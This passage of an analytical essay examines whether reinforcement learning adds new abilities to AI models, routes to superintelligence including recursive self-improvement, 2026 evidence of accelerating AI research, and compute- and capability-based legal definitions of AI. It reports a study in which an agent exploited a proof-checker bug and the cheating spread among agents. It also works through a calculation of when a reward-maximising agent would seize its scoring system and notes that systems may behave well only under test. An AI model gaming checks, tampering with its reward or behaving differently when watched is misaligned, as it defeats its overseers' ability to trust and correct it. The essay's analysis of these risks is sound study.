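Two later experiments mostly support Yue and colleagues. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), RL on a 14-billion-parameter model raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. The paper concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can solve. That is a lot to conclude from a drop in pass@64 that would amount to a single problem on a 30-problem test, the size of one year's AIME.

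In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) looked at which parts of an answer RL changes. On 120 AIME problems, RL raised a small model's pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The researchers then let the base model write the answers and replaced its choice of token only where the two models' first choices differed, about 4% of the time.

| Method | Solved with one try | Solved with 16 tries |
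| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Base model with 4% of tokens from the RL model | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| RL model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Over 256 tries, the mixture solved 67.5% of the problems and the RL model 61.4%, so RL had removed some variety that the mixture kept. One word accounts for about a third of the gain. The RL model nearly always opened with "Alright, I have this problem", and starting this way apparently leads a model to work more carefully.

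A mixed answer is about 6,200 tokens long, so 4% is roughly 250 decisions, each of which affects everything after it. RL may therefore teach more than the 4% suggests. Similarly, a grandmaster who whispered two moves per game to a club player would change about 5% of the moves and could probably turn many losses into wins. The same experiment counts against the idea that RL only makes a model favour its own most probable answers, because doing that directly, without RL, brought no consistent gain on AIME.

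Part of the dispute is about what counts as having an ability. With enough tries, an untrained Go network that moves at random would play a perfect game, though its chance of playing any particular sequence of 100 moves is less than one in 10^200. Self-play only changes the probabilities of moves the network could already make, but nobody would say that the untrained network knew how to play Go. Yue and colleagues accept that pass@k means little when k is astronomically large, which is why they stop at practical values such as 128 or 1,024. If a model needs 100 tries to succeed, making success more likely improves an ability it already has. If it needs 10^200, making success more likely amounts to learning a new ability, and the boundary lies somewhere between those numbers.

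The experiments also used fairly small models, and some of the training runs lasted only a few hundred steps. Companies with the strongest models spend far more on RL, and Yue and colleagues suggest that larger scale and longer interaction with an environment might give different results. There is good evidence that short RL on a fixed set of problems mostly makes existing ability reliable, but we can conclude little from it about the training behind the leading models of late 2026.

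### Where the answers can't be checked

In mathematics, AI has surpassed humans on some problems, including the Riemann hypothesis. The proof wasn't in any training data, so copying can't explain it, although combining ideas from many papers may have helped. The proof doesn't show which stage of training mattered most, and the leading companies publish too little about their methods for outsiders to separate the effects of pretraining, RL and the computation spent on the problem itself.

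Mathematics has the same advantages as Go. A proof checker can mark millions of attempts, and persuasive wording doesn't affect the result. Most work can't be checked this way. No program can check whether a legal strategy was wise or whether a history book gives a fair account of a war.

Silver and Sutton think grounded rewards can fill this gap. A health assistant could learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate, and a tutor from exam results. But these rewards can be slow to arrive. A tutor may wait months for a single exam, while AlphaGo Zero's first run finished about 19 games a second. Silver and Sutton acknowledge that physical experience takes time and suggest that this may naturally slow improvement.

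A more serious difficulty is that a measurement is only a stand-in for what people want. A tutor rewarded for exam results may teach tricks for passing exams. Silver and Sutton list profit and likes among the possible signals, but companies that pursue those don't always serve their customers well. They propose using feedback from users to adjust the reward, so that people can correct a bad one by trial and error. This should work when mistakes are small and visible. It is much less reassuring for a system that can do great damage before anyone notices, and they warn that people have fewer chances to intervene when agents act alone for long periods.

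Human raters may also be less of a limit than the third premise suggests. Recognising good work is often easier than producing it, so many people who couldn't write a good novel can tell when they are reading one. A system that learns from their ratings could become a better novelist than any of them. But the ratings would stop helping once the differences became too subtle for the raters to see.

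Current systems are much better at work that can be checked. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The Riemann proof and the best agent's failures on most Remote Labor Index projects fit this description, although scores on that index are also rising fast.

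Training is probably not the only cause of the difference. Automatic checks also help after training, because they let people use the best of many tries. A mathematician can run a system a thousand times and publish the one proof that the checker accepts, so the relevant measure is something like pass@1,000. A client who orders a logo or a market report usually gets one attempt, and no program can pick the best of a thousand, so pass@1 is the better measure for that work. A model equally able at both kinds of work would therefore look far better at mathematics.

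Success at some dangerous tasks is easy to check. An attempt to break into a computer either succeeds or fails, and a developer can let a model practise on copies of real software millions of times. If learning from results is how systems surpass the best people, hacking is likely to be one of the early areas where they do, perhaps long before the same system can run a small business.

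## From general AI to superintelligence: scale, collectives and recursive improvement

A system that did most cognitive work about as well as a median person would still be far from superintelligence, which Genewein and colleagues define as outperforming tens of thousands of coordinated experts at virtually everything. They describe four ways to get there, and progress on one can speed up the others.

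| Route | What changes | New kind of training needed? | What could stop it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling | The amount of computation and data, and the size of the model | No | Shortages of data, money, chips or energy |
| New paradigms | The design of the system or the way it learns | Often | Nobody finds a better one |
| Collectives | The number of copies and their organisation | No | Work that can't be divided, and errors that all the copies share |
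| Recursive improvement | Who does AI research | Not necessarily | Research gets harder faster than AI speeds it up |

If scaling or collectives turned out to be enough, superintelligence would have no training method of its own.

### Scaling

Genewein and colleagues measure scale by effective compute, the amount of computation adjusted for how well the algorithms use it. They estimate its yearly growth by multiplying three trends. Each year, chips deliver about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on chips, and better algorithms get the same result from about a third of the computation. The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

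Even if spending stopped growing, they expect the computing cost of a fixed job to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years. This matters for risk even if the best systems stop improving, because AI runs that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux would become affordable for almost anyone, including defenders.

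It is less clear how much more intelligent a system would become with extra computation. Prediction can be seen as a search through possible explanations and planning as a search through possible actions, so more computation allows more searching. But the computation needed for blind search grows exponentially with depth. A chess position has roughly 35 legal moves, so a program that examined every line of play would need more than a thousand times as much computation to look two moves further ahead. Good chess programs avoid this by learning which moves to ignore.

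Language models improve more predictably. Over a wide range, their prediction loss falls as a power of the computation used in training. If the exponent were −0.05, for example, ten times the computation would lower the loss by 11%, and halving the loss would take about a million times the computation. A small fall in loss can still bring a useful new skill, so these curves are little help in predicting when a model will become superhuman at, say, drug design.

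The best-known obstacle is data, since developers may run out of good new text later this decade. Training a model on its own raw output can make it worse, but developers can use extra computation to improve the output before training on it, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own search. Genewein and colleagues therefore think a shortage of data may slow progress without stopping it. Money and energy are harder to replace than data. Hardware is also a limit, because chips in a large data centre can spend much of their time waiting for data from one another.

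### New paradigms

Genewein and colleagues distinguish extensions of the current approach, such as better memory, from paradigm changes, such as replacing prediction with reinforcement learning from the start or building chips that work more like brain cells. This is the route by which a new training method could lead to superintelligence, but nobody can forecast such a change. Past gains in algorithmic efficiency came mostly from many small changes rather than a few breakthroughs.

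One argument that a new paradigm will be necessary is the abstraction barrier, a hypothesis from Alexander Lerchner, one of their co-authors. Current models learn mainly from concepts that people have already put into words. Lerchner argues that they can recombine these concepts but can't discover fundamentally new ones, because that requires an agent whose experiences connect symbols to physical reality. AlphaGo Zero's new Go sequences don't refute this, since people had given it the rules and the goal.

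The claim about experience raises the same dispute as the Chinese room. A weaker version, that new concepts have to be tested against the world, is more convincing. An AI could propose a thousand theories of ageing in an afternoon, but testing them in mice would still take years because the mice have to age. In either version, a single system might level off near human ability while a large group of such systems went further.

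### Collectives

Educating a person takes decades, but once an AI system has been trained, anyone with enough chips can run more copies of it, and each copy can start with everything the original has learned. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of AI workers could grow about 25-fold a year. They find it hard to argue that billions of human-level systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than today's systems, would not amount to superintelligence.

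Such a group could be organised differently from a human company. Managers exist partly because a chief executive can't talk to 100,000 employees, but an AI chief executive more or less could. Systems might also trade with one another in markets, without anyone in charge.

Adding copies helps less when work has to happen in sequence. If a tenth of a project can't be divided, more copies can speed it up at most tenfold, although faster copies could exceed that limit. Copies also tend to share blind spots. Suppose each of five reviewers has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a bridge design. All five miss it about once in 3,000 times if their mistakes are independent, but once in five if they are copies that always make the same mistake. Human organisations get much of their strength from people who know different things, whereas Genewein and colleagues say that specialisation among today's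 AI agents is often superficial.

Long chains of work are another difficulty. Ding and Wang (2026), in *Grounded Scaling*, consider an agent that buys supplies in six steps, from finding a seller to checking the delivery. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 53% of the time. They conclude that agents need more predictable environments, and they favour commercial supply platforms as a source of reliable feedback. Both work for Alibaba, which runs such platforms. Their calculation assumes that the agent never retries a failed step. If it could notice each failure and retry the step once, the chain would succeed 94% of the time, so reliability depends heavily on whether agents can recognise their own mistakes.

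Training still matters on this route, because the copies have to be capable and willing to cooperate. But a developer could get from one human-level system to a superhuman organisation by changing only how many copies run and how they work together.

### Recursive improvement

In recursive improvement, AI takes over part of the research that produces better AI. Genewein and colleagues describe three forms. In the first, AI improves the code, the learning algorithm or the chips. In the second, it produces something that later systems can reuse, such as a proof, a software tool or better training data. The third is specialisation, in which a group divides labour more efficiently and reinvests the resources this frees. People have improved mostly in the second and third ways. Einstein, for example, relied on earlier physicists' work to develop general relativity and on other people to grow his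 food.

Limited forms of recursive improvement already exist. AI tunes the settings of training runs, helps to lay out chips and writes research code. It might invent a new training method, or it might just make the current one cheaper.

### Good's argument for an explosion

Good's 1965 paper on ultraintelligent machines contains the classic argument. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. People will build a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity.
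2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So this machine could design a better machine than people can, including one better than itself.
4. The better machine could design a still better one, and so on.
5. So machine intelligence would quickly leave human intelligence far behind.

The third step has a gap because Good compares the machine with individuals, but thousands of people using powerful tools will probably have built it. A machine that is a better engineer than any one of them might still be worse than the whole team at designing its successor. Running thousands of copies of the machine would largely solve this problem, so Good's argument also depends on the collective route.

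The fifth step also doesn't follow from the fourth alone. Suppose the second machine is 10% better than the first, the third is 5% better than the second, and each later gain is half the one before. Every machine designs a better one, but none is ever more than about 21% better than the first. An explosion requires gains that don't shrink like this or take longer and longer to achieve.

The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on this assumption about growth in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). One of his objections is that good ideas become harder to find. Sustaining Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research is similar, each improvement will take more work than the last.

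Genewein and colleagues reply that AI researchers are much easier to multiply than human ones. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company can run 18 times as many AI researchers after about 15 months. Part of that growth comes from higher spending, so at constant cost the same increase would take nearly two years. This is still far quicker than training people, but it doesn't fully answer Thorstad, because the next improvement may need another 18-fold increase. The outcome depends on whether research effort grows faster than the difficulty of making further improvements.

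Another objection is that bottlenecks would slow recursive improvement. If AI writes the code for an experiment in a minute but the experiment takes a month to run, faster coding hardly helps. Better researchers can get around some of this by choosing more informative experiments or running smaller ones, but they would still have to wait for chip factories to be built.

Thorstad also points out that exponential growth in computing power has often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess and weather forecasting. This counts against an intelligence explosion, but not necessarily against superintelligence. Over decades, steady gains took chess programs from beginner level to far beyond any human player. Physical limits guarantee that growth will end, but there is no obvious reason why it should end near the human level.

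### What speeding up would look like

A simple model makes the disagreement more precise. Let C be the capability of AI, and let its growth rate depend on how capable it already is:

(increase in C per month) / C = k × C^s

The constant k sets the initial speed, and s determines whether progress accelerates or slows. Each doubling of C multiplies the growth rate by 2^s, so the next doubling takes 2^(−s) times as long. Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months.

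| s | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Total time for ten doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 16 days | 40 months |
| 0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| −0.5 | 17 months | 23 years | 75 years |

When s is 0.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the one before. The times add up to a finite total:

12 + 8.5 + 6 + 4.2 + … = 12 / (1 − 0.707) ≈ 41 months

In the model, capability becomes infinite after 41 months, a point mathematicians call a singularity. When s is 0, growth is exponential. When s is −0.5, each doubling takes 1.41 times as long as the last, so AI keeps improving itself without an explosion.

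The value of s depends on how quickly research effort grows compared with the difficulty of further gains. Suppose that doubling AI's capability doubles the research it can do. If the next doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the last, s is 0.5. If it takes twice as much, s is 0, and if it takes 2.83 times as much, s is −0.5. Good's conclusion holds only if s stays above zero for long enough, and Thorstad's objections are reasons to expect that it won't.

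Growth cannot actually become infinite. With s at 0.5, the thirtieth doubling would take 23 minutes, which is less time than it takes to train a large model or build a power station to run it. Long before then, waiting for experiments and hardware would push s below zero, and the curve would flatten into an S shape. But the model reaches ten doublings, a thousandfold increase, before its fortieth month, so an explosion that stopped there could still change the world. The three curves are also hard to distinguish early on, because the first doubling takes 12 months in each.

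### Measurements from late 2026

The most detailed evidence comes from an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined internal data, including the test scores of unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

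The main measurement was Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when all developers' models were included, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others.

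*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it. If that means 80% of the extra speed, Anthropic would have progressed at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

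Outsiders can check only part of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump in ability followed by progress at the old speed, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out. He adds that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away.

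That extrapolation calls for caution because a doubled rate of progress is only an acceleration, and an explosion requires the rate to keep rising. The index also can't be used directly in the model above, because nobody knows how many points equal a doubling of capability. And the evidence is mostly about tasks with clear answers, where AI is strongest.

The amount of code AI writes is a worse guide. Thomas Kwa of METR considered what an eightfold rise in Anthropic's code output would mean for its research. If coding used to take half of researchers' time, a standard economic formula gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research. If research needed code and other work in fixed proportions, even instant coding could only double research output. Kwa thinks such a large rise in code counts against fixed proportions, though others at METR disagree with his analysis. One commenter said that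 easier coding let them test more product ideas, but that they found good ones about as often as before.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" at Google DeepMind, although AI was automating some parts of the process with people still involved.

On 29 November, however, the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent progress, according to *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026). Google had released four Gemini 4 models in five weeks. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) explains that the term meant AI helping researchers to design models, generate training data and fix bugs, and that Kavukcuoglu did not claim the process runs by itself.

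The two statements may be compatible. AI could be doing much of the work while research gets harder at about the same rate, so progress would stay steady but would slow down without AI. Four releases in five weeks don't show how fast the products' abilities are growing. Kavukcuoglu's remark is also much weaker evidence than a measurement, though it is more recent than the October report.

METR's finding about training computation suggests that changes in training matter as well as scale. If faster growth in computation isn't behind the speed-up at Anthropic, better algorithms or better data probably are. However, an algorithm can become much more efficient without becoming a new kind of learning.

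### The evaluation problem

Whoever does the research, someone or something has to judge whether a new system is better than the old one. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem, and think recursive improvement could stall or go wrong if evaluation can't keep up with the new systems.

Suppose an AI proposes 1,000 changes to its training program, and an automatic test accepts every good change but also 1% of the bad ones. If 100 of the changes are good, the test accepts those 100 and nine bad ones, so about 92% of the accepted changes are improvements. Later, when the easy improvements are gone, perhaps only one proposal in 1,000 is good. The test then accepts one good change and about ten bad ones, so only about 9% of the accepted changes are improvements, even though the test is as accurate as before on both good and bad changes.

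Mistakes are also not random when a system is trying hard to pass a check. Genewein and colleagues describe a study in which a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent discovered a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread quickly through the group. Some other agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and eventually staged a boycott, but had no power to stop the cheating.

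The study suggests that AI could help to police other AI, provided the honest agents have a protected way to report problems and the others can't change their minds. Developers could also have AI write new tests, or judge systems by open-ended results such as scientific discoveries. But new tests may have new bugs, and discoveries are too rare and slow to guide thousands of small changes. Once a system surpasses human level, comparing its answers with an expert's no longer works either. Ding and Wang argue that errors in the checks a system learns from limit how far it can improve.

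A process that can't recognise improvements should eventually stop making them. But success at hacking is very easy to check, so a system could keep getting better at hacking long after it had stopped getting better at giving wise advice. It is harder to test whether the system would misuse that ability, since it might behave well only while somebody is checking.

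## Definitions that name the training method, in law and risk analysis

Safety rules often have to apply before anyone can test the system they cover. A developer planning a training run knows what data, how many chips and what kind of reward the run will use, but not exactly what the model will be able to do. Some laws and risk analyses therefore define a category of AI partly by how the systems in it were trained.

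### Self-supervision in the EU's AI Act

The 2021 draft of the European Union's AI Act defined AI by method, listing machine learning, logic-based and statistical approaches. In *The Switch, the Ladder, and the Matrix*, Mökander, Sheth and colleagues (2023) call this definition "broad by any standard". They also want classifications to be stable over time, which is difficult to achieve with a list of techniques. The final Act (2024) drops the list and defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions or decisions.

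A training method does appear in the definition of a "general-purpose AI model", the Act's closest equivalent to general AI. Such a model displays "significant generality", performs a wide range of distinct tasks competently, and can be built into many other products. The definition covers these models "including where" they were trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale, so self-supervision is an example, not a condition. The imaginary twin of K2-Horizon, whose pretraining labels people typed by hand, would still qualify. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* keeps this wording.

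The Act's recitals, which explain its articles, treat the training method as evidence that a model is general. Under Recital 98, quoted by the European Commission, regulators should regard a model as general if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data using self-supervision at scale. GPT-2 was larger than that and was trained this way, but it was bad at summarising. The 8 million web pages it was trained on may no longer count as a "large amount" of data, but size and method together don't guarantee competence.

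Guidelines from 2025 use a different indicator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP) and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. There are exceptions in both directions. The law firm Freshfields gives the examples of models that only transcribe speech or upscale images, which are too narrow to count however much computation their training used. The guidelines aren't legally binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

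President Biden's executive order of October 2023 created a comparable category in the United States, the "dual-use foundation model". A model qualified if it was trained on broad data, generally used self-supervision, had at least tens of billions of parameters and was useful in many contexts. It also had to perform very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or be easy to modify so that it would. Only this last condition concerns danger, and it doesn't depend on the training method. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

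### Counting operations

Developers can estimate a run's computation in advance with a simple rule:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × training tokens

For each token, training takes roughly two operations per parameter to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. K2-Horizon's largest model uses 23 billion parameters per token and learned from about 17 trillion tokens in pretraining and mid-training, so those stages took about 2.3 × 10^24 operations.

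| Threshold | Where it appears | What it triggers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10^23 | The Commission's guidelines | The model probably counts as general-purpose |
| 10^25 | The AI Act | The law presumes that the model is among the most capable and poses "systemic risk" |
| 10^26 | Biden's order; California's SB 53 (2025) | Reporting to the government under the order; transparency and safety duties under SB 53 |

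K2-Horizon is well above the first threshold and below the second. A developer that crosses the second must notify the Commission within two weeks, but may argue that its model isn't that capable. The Commission can also designate a model that used less computation as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. So the Act uses computation only as a first estimate of capability.

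*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) defends this kind of rule on the grounds that larger training runs have produced more capable models, which can do more harm. It also recommends updating the thresholds and combining them with other measures. The link between computation and capability has since weakened. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that pretraining made up 90–99% of training computation when the EU drafted the Act. Developers now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, synthetic data and distillation, and rules often don't count the computation these methods use. With distillation, for example, a company could use 10^26 operations to train a large model, then train a small one on its answers with a hundredth as many. The small model might be nearly as good at programming, but a rule that counted only its own training run would class it as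 low-risk.

In December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models. Anthropic had described 10^26 as a starting point when it supported SB 53, but since June it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do.

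In *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure bad news for proposed international agreements that depend on monitoring large computing clusters, because the total includes reinforcement learning. A commenter replied that the word "most" means the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more. The qualification is fair, but a rule meant to cover frontier models would still miss several of them.

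Others complain that the 10^25 threshold covers too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed it by the end of 2028. The Commission listed a review of the threshold among its 2026 priorities (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote that the Commission hadn't committed to changing it, despite requests from experts and EU governments.

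The two complaints come from different aims. A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as developers use more computation, while one meant to cover every model above a fixed level of danger has to fall as algorithms improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the same ability needs a third as much computation each year as the year before. At that rate, a skill that took 10^26 operations in 2023 would take under 4 × 10^24 in 2026. The AI Act requires the first kind of threshold because it compares each model with the most advanced ones, so a model could lose its "systemic risk" label without becoming less dangerous.

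### Limits on prediction loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes measuring the result of pretraining instead. Developers would compare their models' average prediction loss, or equivalently perplexity, which is e raised to that loss. They would agree on a limit and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Unlike a count of operations, this measure accounts for better algorithms.

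Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of the figures, with overall ability measured by a capability index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
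| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 was the best predictor of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning to reason. The comparison shows that a limit on one stage of training can miss large gains from another, although it isn't a controlled experiment. Kaplan also warns that a limit on loss could push developers towards reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

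Loss is also hard to compare between companies. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's. If a word has a total loss of 1.2, the loss per token is 1.2 when the word is one token and 0.6 when it is split into two. Measuring loss per character would fix this if everyone used the same test text.

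A fixed limit on pretraining loss might not last long either. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. At the old rate, OpenAI would have taken over four years to reach a limit set 0.1 below its current loss. At the new rate, it would take less than eight months.

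### Definitions by capability

In September 2025, the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that defines artificial superintelligence without mentioning how it learned. The definition covers systems that work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and may be able to modify themselves in ways that could escape human control. Matching people is a low bar for superintelligence, and many researchers would call a system at that level AGI.

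The senators' bill defines the AI they fear by its abilities, but it requires the government to evaluate systems based on computation, covering those that used more than 10^26 operations. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 would be exempt.

The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes superintelligence as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This makes clear what the signatories oppose, and a new training method wouldn't create a loophole. But a ban on development has to stop a project before the system exists, and nobody can yet calculate from a training plan whether a model will be able to run a cyberattack.

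### Agents trained to plan far ahead

Some risk analyses single out a training method because they think it makes a system want the wrong things, whatever category the system belongs to. Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, a paper in *Science*, focus on agents that plan over long periods to achieve a goal, especially those that learn by reinforcement. The argument goes roughly like this:

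1. Such an agent chooses the plan that it expects to bring the most reward over a long period.
2. If the agent is capable enough, the best plan may be to take control of its own reward and stop people from interfering.
3. No test can reliably show that the agent is safe. It may behave well because it recognises the test, and giving it a real chance to take control would be dangerous.
4. Governments should therefore prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and control the resources needed to build them.

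A small calculation shows why the length of time matters. Suppose an agent earns 1 point per step for doing its job, but could instead spend 200 steps earning nothing while it takes over the scoring system, then collect 2 points per step forever. Future points are discounted by a factor γ per step, so a point t steps away is worth γ^t.

| γ | Value of doing the job | Value of taking control |
| --- | --- | --- |
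| 0.99 | 100 | 27 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 1,637 |

The agent does its job with the lower γ, even if it knows how to take control, but takes over with the higher one. A regulator could look for γ in the training code, so it is one of the few risk factors anyone can check before training.

The calculation assumes that the trained agent maximises its reward, but a network might instead learn habits that brought reward during training. Those habits could be harmless, or harmful in some other way. The third step doesn't depend on this assumption, because any system that recognises tests and has a reason to pass them makes test results less reliable.

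An AI system can also plan for the long term without being trained on long-term rewards. A language model that has only learned to predict text can write a five-year business plan, because people have written many of them. Software that repeatedly prompts the model for the next step and carries it out could pursue the plan for years. A rule about long-horizon training would miss this system, but it would cover many agents that companies train to work on tasks for hours. The requirement that an agent be "sufficiently capable" would have to exclude the harmless ones, so this category also depends on capability.

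### A predictor without goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) extend the concern to imitation. People try to stay alive and sometimes deceive one another, so a system that imitates them may learn to do the same. Reinforcement learning adds the risk that the system will find unintended ways to get reward, such as flattering the people who rate it. Either method could give a powerful system goals that its developers didn't choose.

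Their alternative, Scientist AI, has one part that generates theories to explain the available data and another that uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Suppose the training data includes a company's claim that its new drug is safe. An ordinary language model learns to write similar claims, whereas Scientist AI would try to explain why the claim was made, and might infer that companies often write this whether or not it is true. Scientist AI could also be used as a guardrail for other systems. If it estimated that an agent's next action had more than, say, a one-in-a-million chance of causing serious harm, other software would block the action.

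The main difficulty is that a good enough predictor is easy to turn into an agent. Somebody could ask it which action would make the most money, take that action and ask again. Bengio and colleagues recognise this danger, so the proposal also needs restrictions on how people use the system. Companies have strong commercial reasons to remove them, because customers would usually rather have the work done than receive a probability.

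Predictions can also influence what they describe. If savers trust a forecast that a bank will fail, they may withdraw their money and make it fail. A system rewarded for accurate forecasts could learn to favor forecasts that cause their own outcomes. Scientist AI's training is meant to prevent this by rewarding good explanations of existing data, not effects on the world. Scientist AI remains a research proposal, since nobody has yet shown that a system built this way can match the best agents.

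If it worked, though, it could be superhuman at answering questions in every field and still have no goals. It might be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition, but not under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which requires autonomy.

### Autonomy as a separate property

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) distinguishes autonomy (acting independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). AlphaFold is highly competent but narrow, and it runs only when someone gives it a protein. A robot vacuum cleaner is fairly autonomous but neither general nor very intelligent. Aguirre, who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks the gravest danger comes from combining all three at or above the level of the best humans. Such a system could replace people completely, and it could pursue goals that nobody understands well enough to control.

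Older classifications often combine how independently a system learns with how independently it acts. Chassang and colleagues contrast "crystallised" AI, which depends on guided learning, with "fluid" AI, which handles new problems more autonomously. But the first property doesn't determine the second. AlphaZero, for example, learned without human games but does nothing until someone starts a match.

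Aguirre considers the technical details of training much less relevant than how developers define the score that training improves. That score is still an important part of the training method, since predicting the next word and winning at Go are different scores. His proposed rules don't name a method. He wants hard caps on the computation used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers of systems that combine the three properties, and lighter rules for limited tools. A cap on the computation used to run AI would also limit how many copies someone could operate and how fast each copy could run, which a training threshold doesn't do.

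Autonomy is an awkward basis for law because users can add it after release by connecting a model to software that lets it act. The AI Act has no separate category for agents, and the European Commission considers the Act's definitions sufficient to cover them. A system without autonomy can also be dangerous if a person supplies the goals. Aguirre himself warns that AI could spread the ability to create weapons of mass destruction.

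### How well each criterion works

| Criterion | Can a regulator apply it before training? | How could a developer avoid it? | When does it go out of date? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method | Yes, from the training plan | Switch methods, or describe the same method differently | When another method reaches the same ability |
| Computation | Yes, approximately | Train more efficiently, or distil a larger model | Within a few years, as algorithms and budgets change |
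| Capability | Only by forecasting | Test badly, or build a model that does worse when tested | Slowly, if the required ability is fixed |

A developer might be able to avoid a method-based rule without any technical work. Genewein and colleagues call next-word prediction "supervised pretraining", so the developer could truthfully say that its model learned by supervised learning. Lawmakers could prevent this by describing the procedure itself, but a developer might then escape the rule by changing the procedure slightly.

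Computation is harder to disguise because large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity. It is weakest as a criterion when somebody modifies an existing model. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies a model normally takes on a provider's obligations only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. A company could use more than 7 × 10^23 operations, over twice as many as GPT-3's entire training took, to teach K2-Horizon new skills without crossing that threshold.

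These weaknesses are a good reason to use the criteria at different times. A regulator can use the planned training method and an estimate of computation to decide which projects to examine early, then test the finished models to find any it wrongly flagged or missed. The AI Act does roughly this with computation and capability, but only for general-purpose models.

### A narrow biology model

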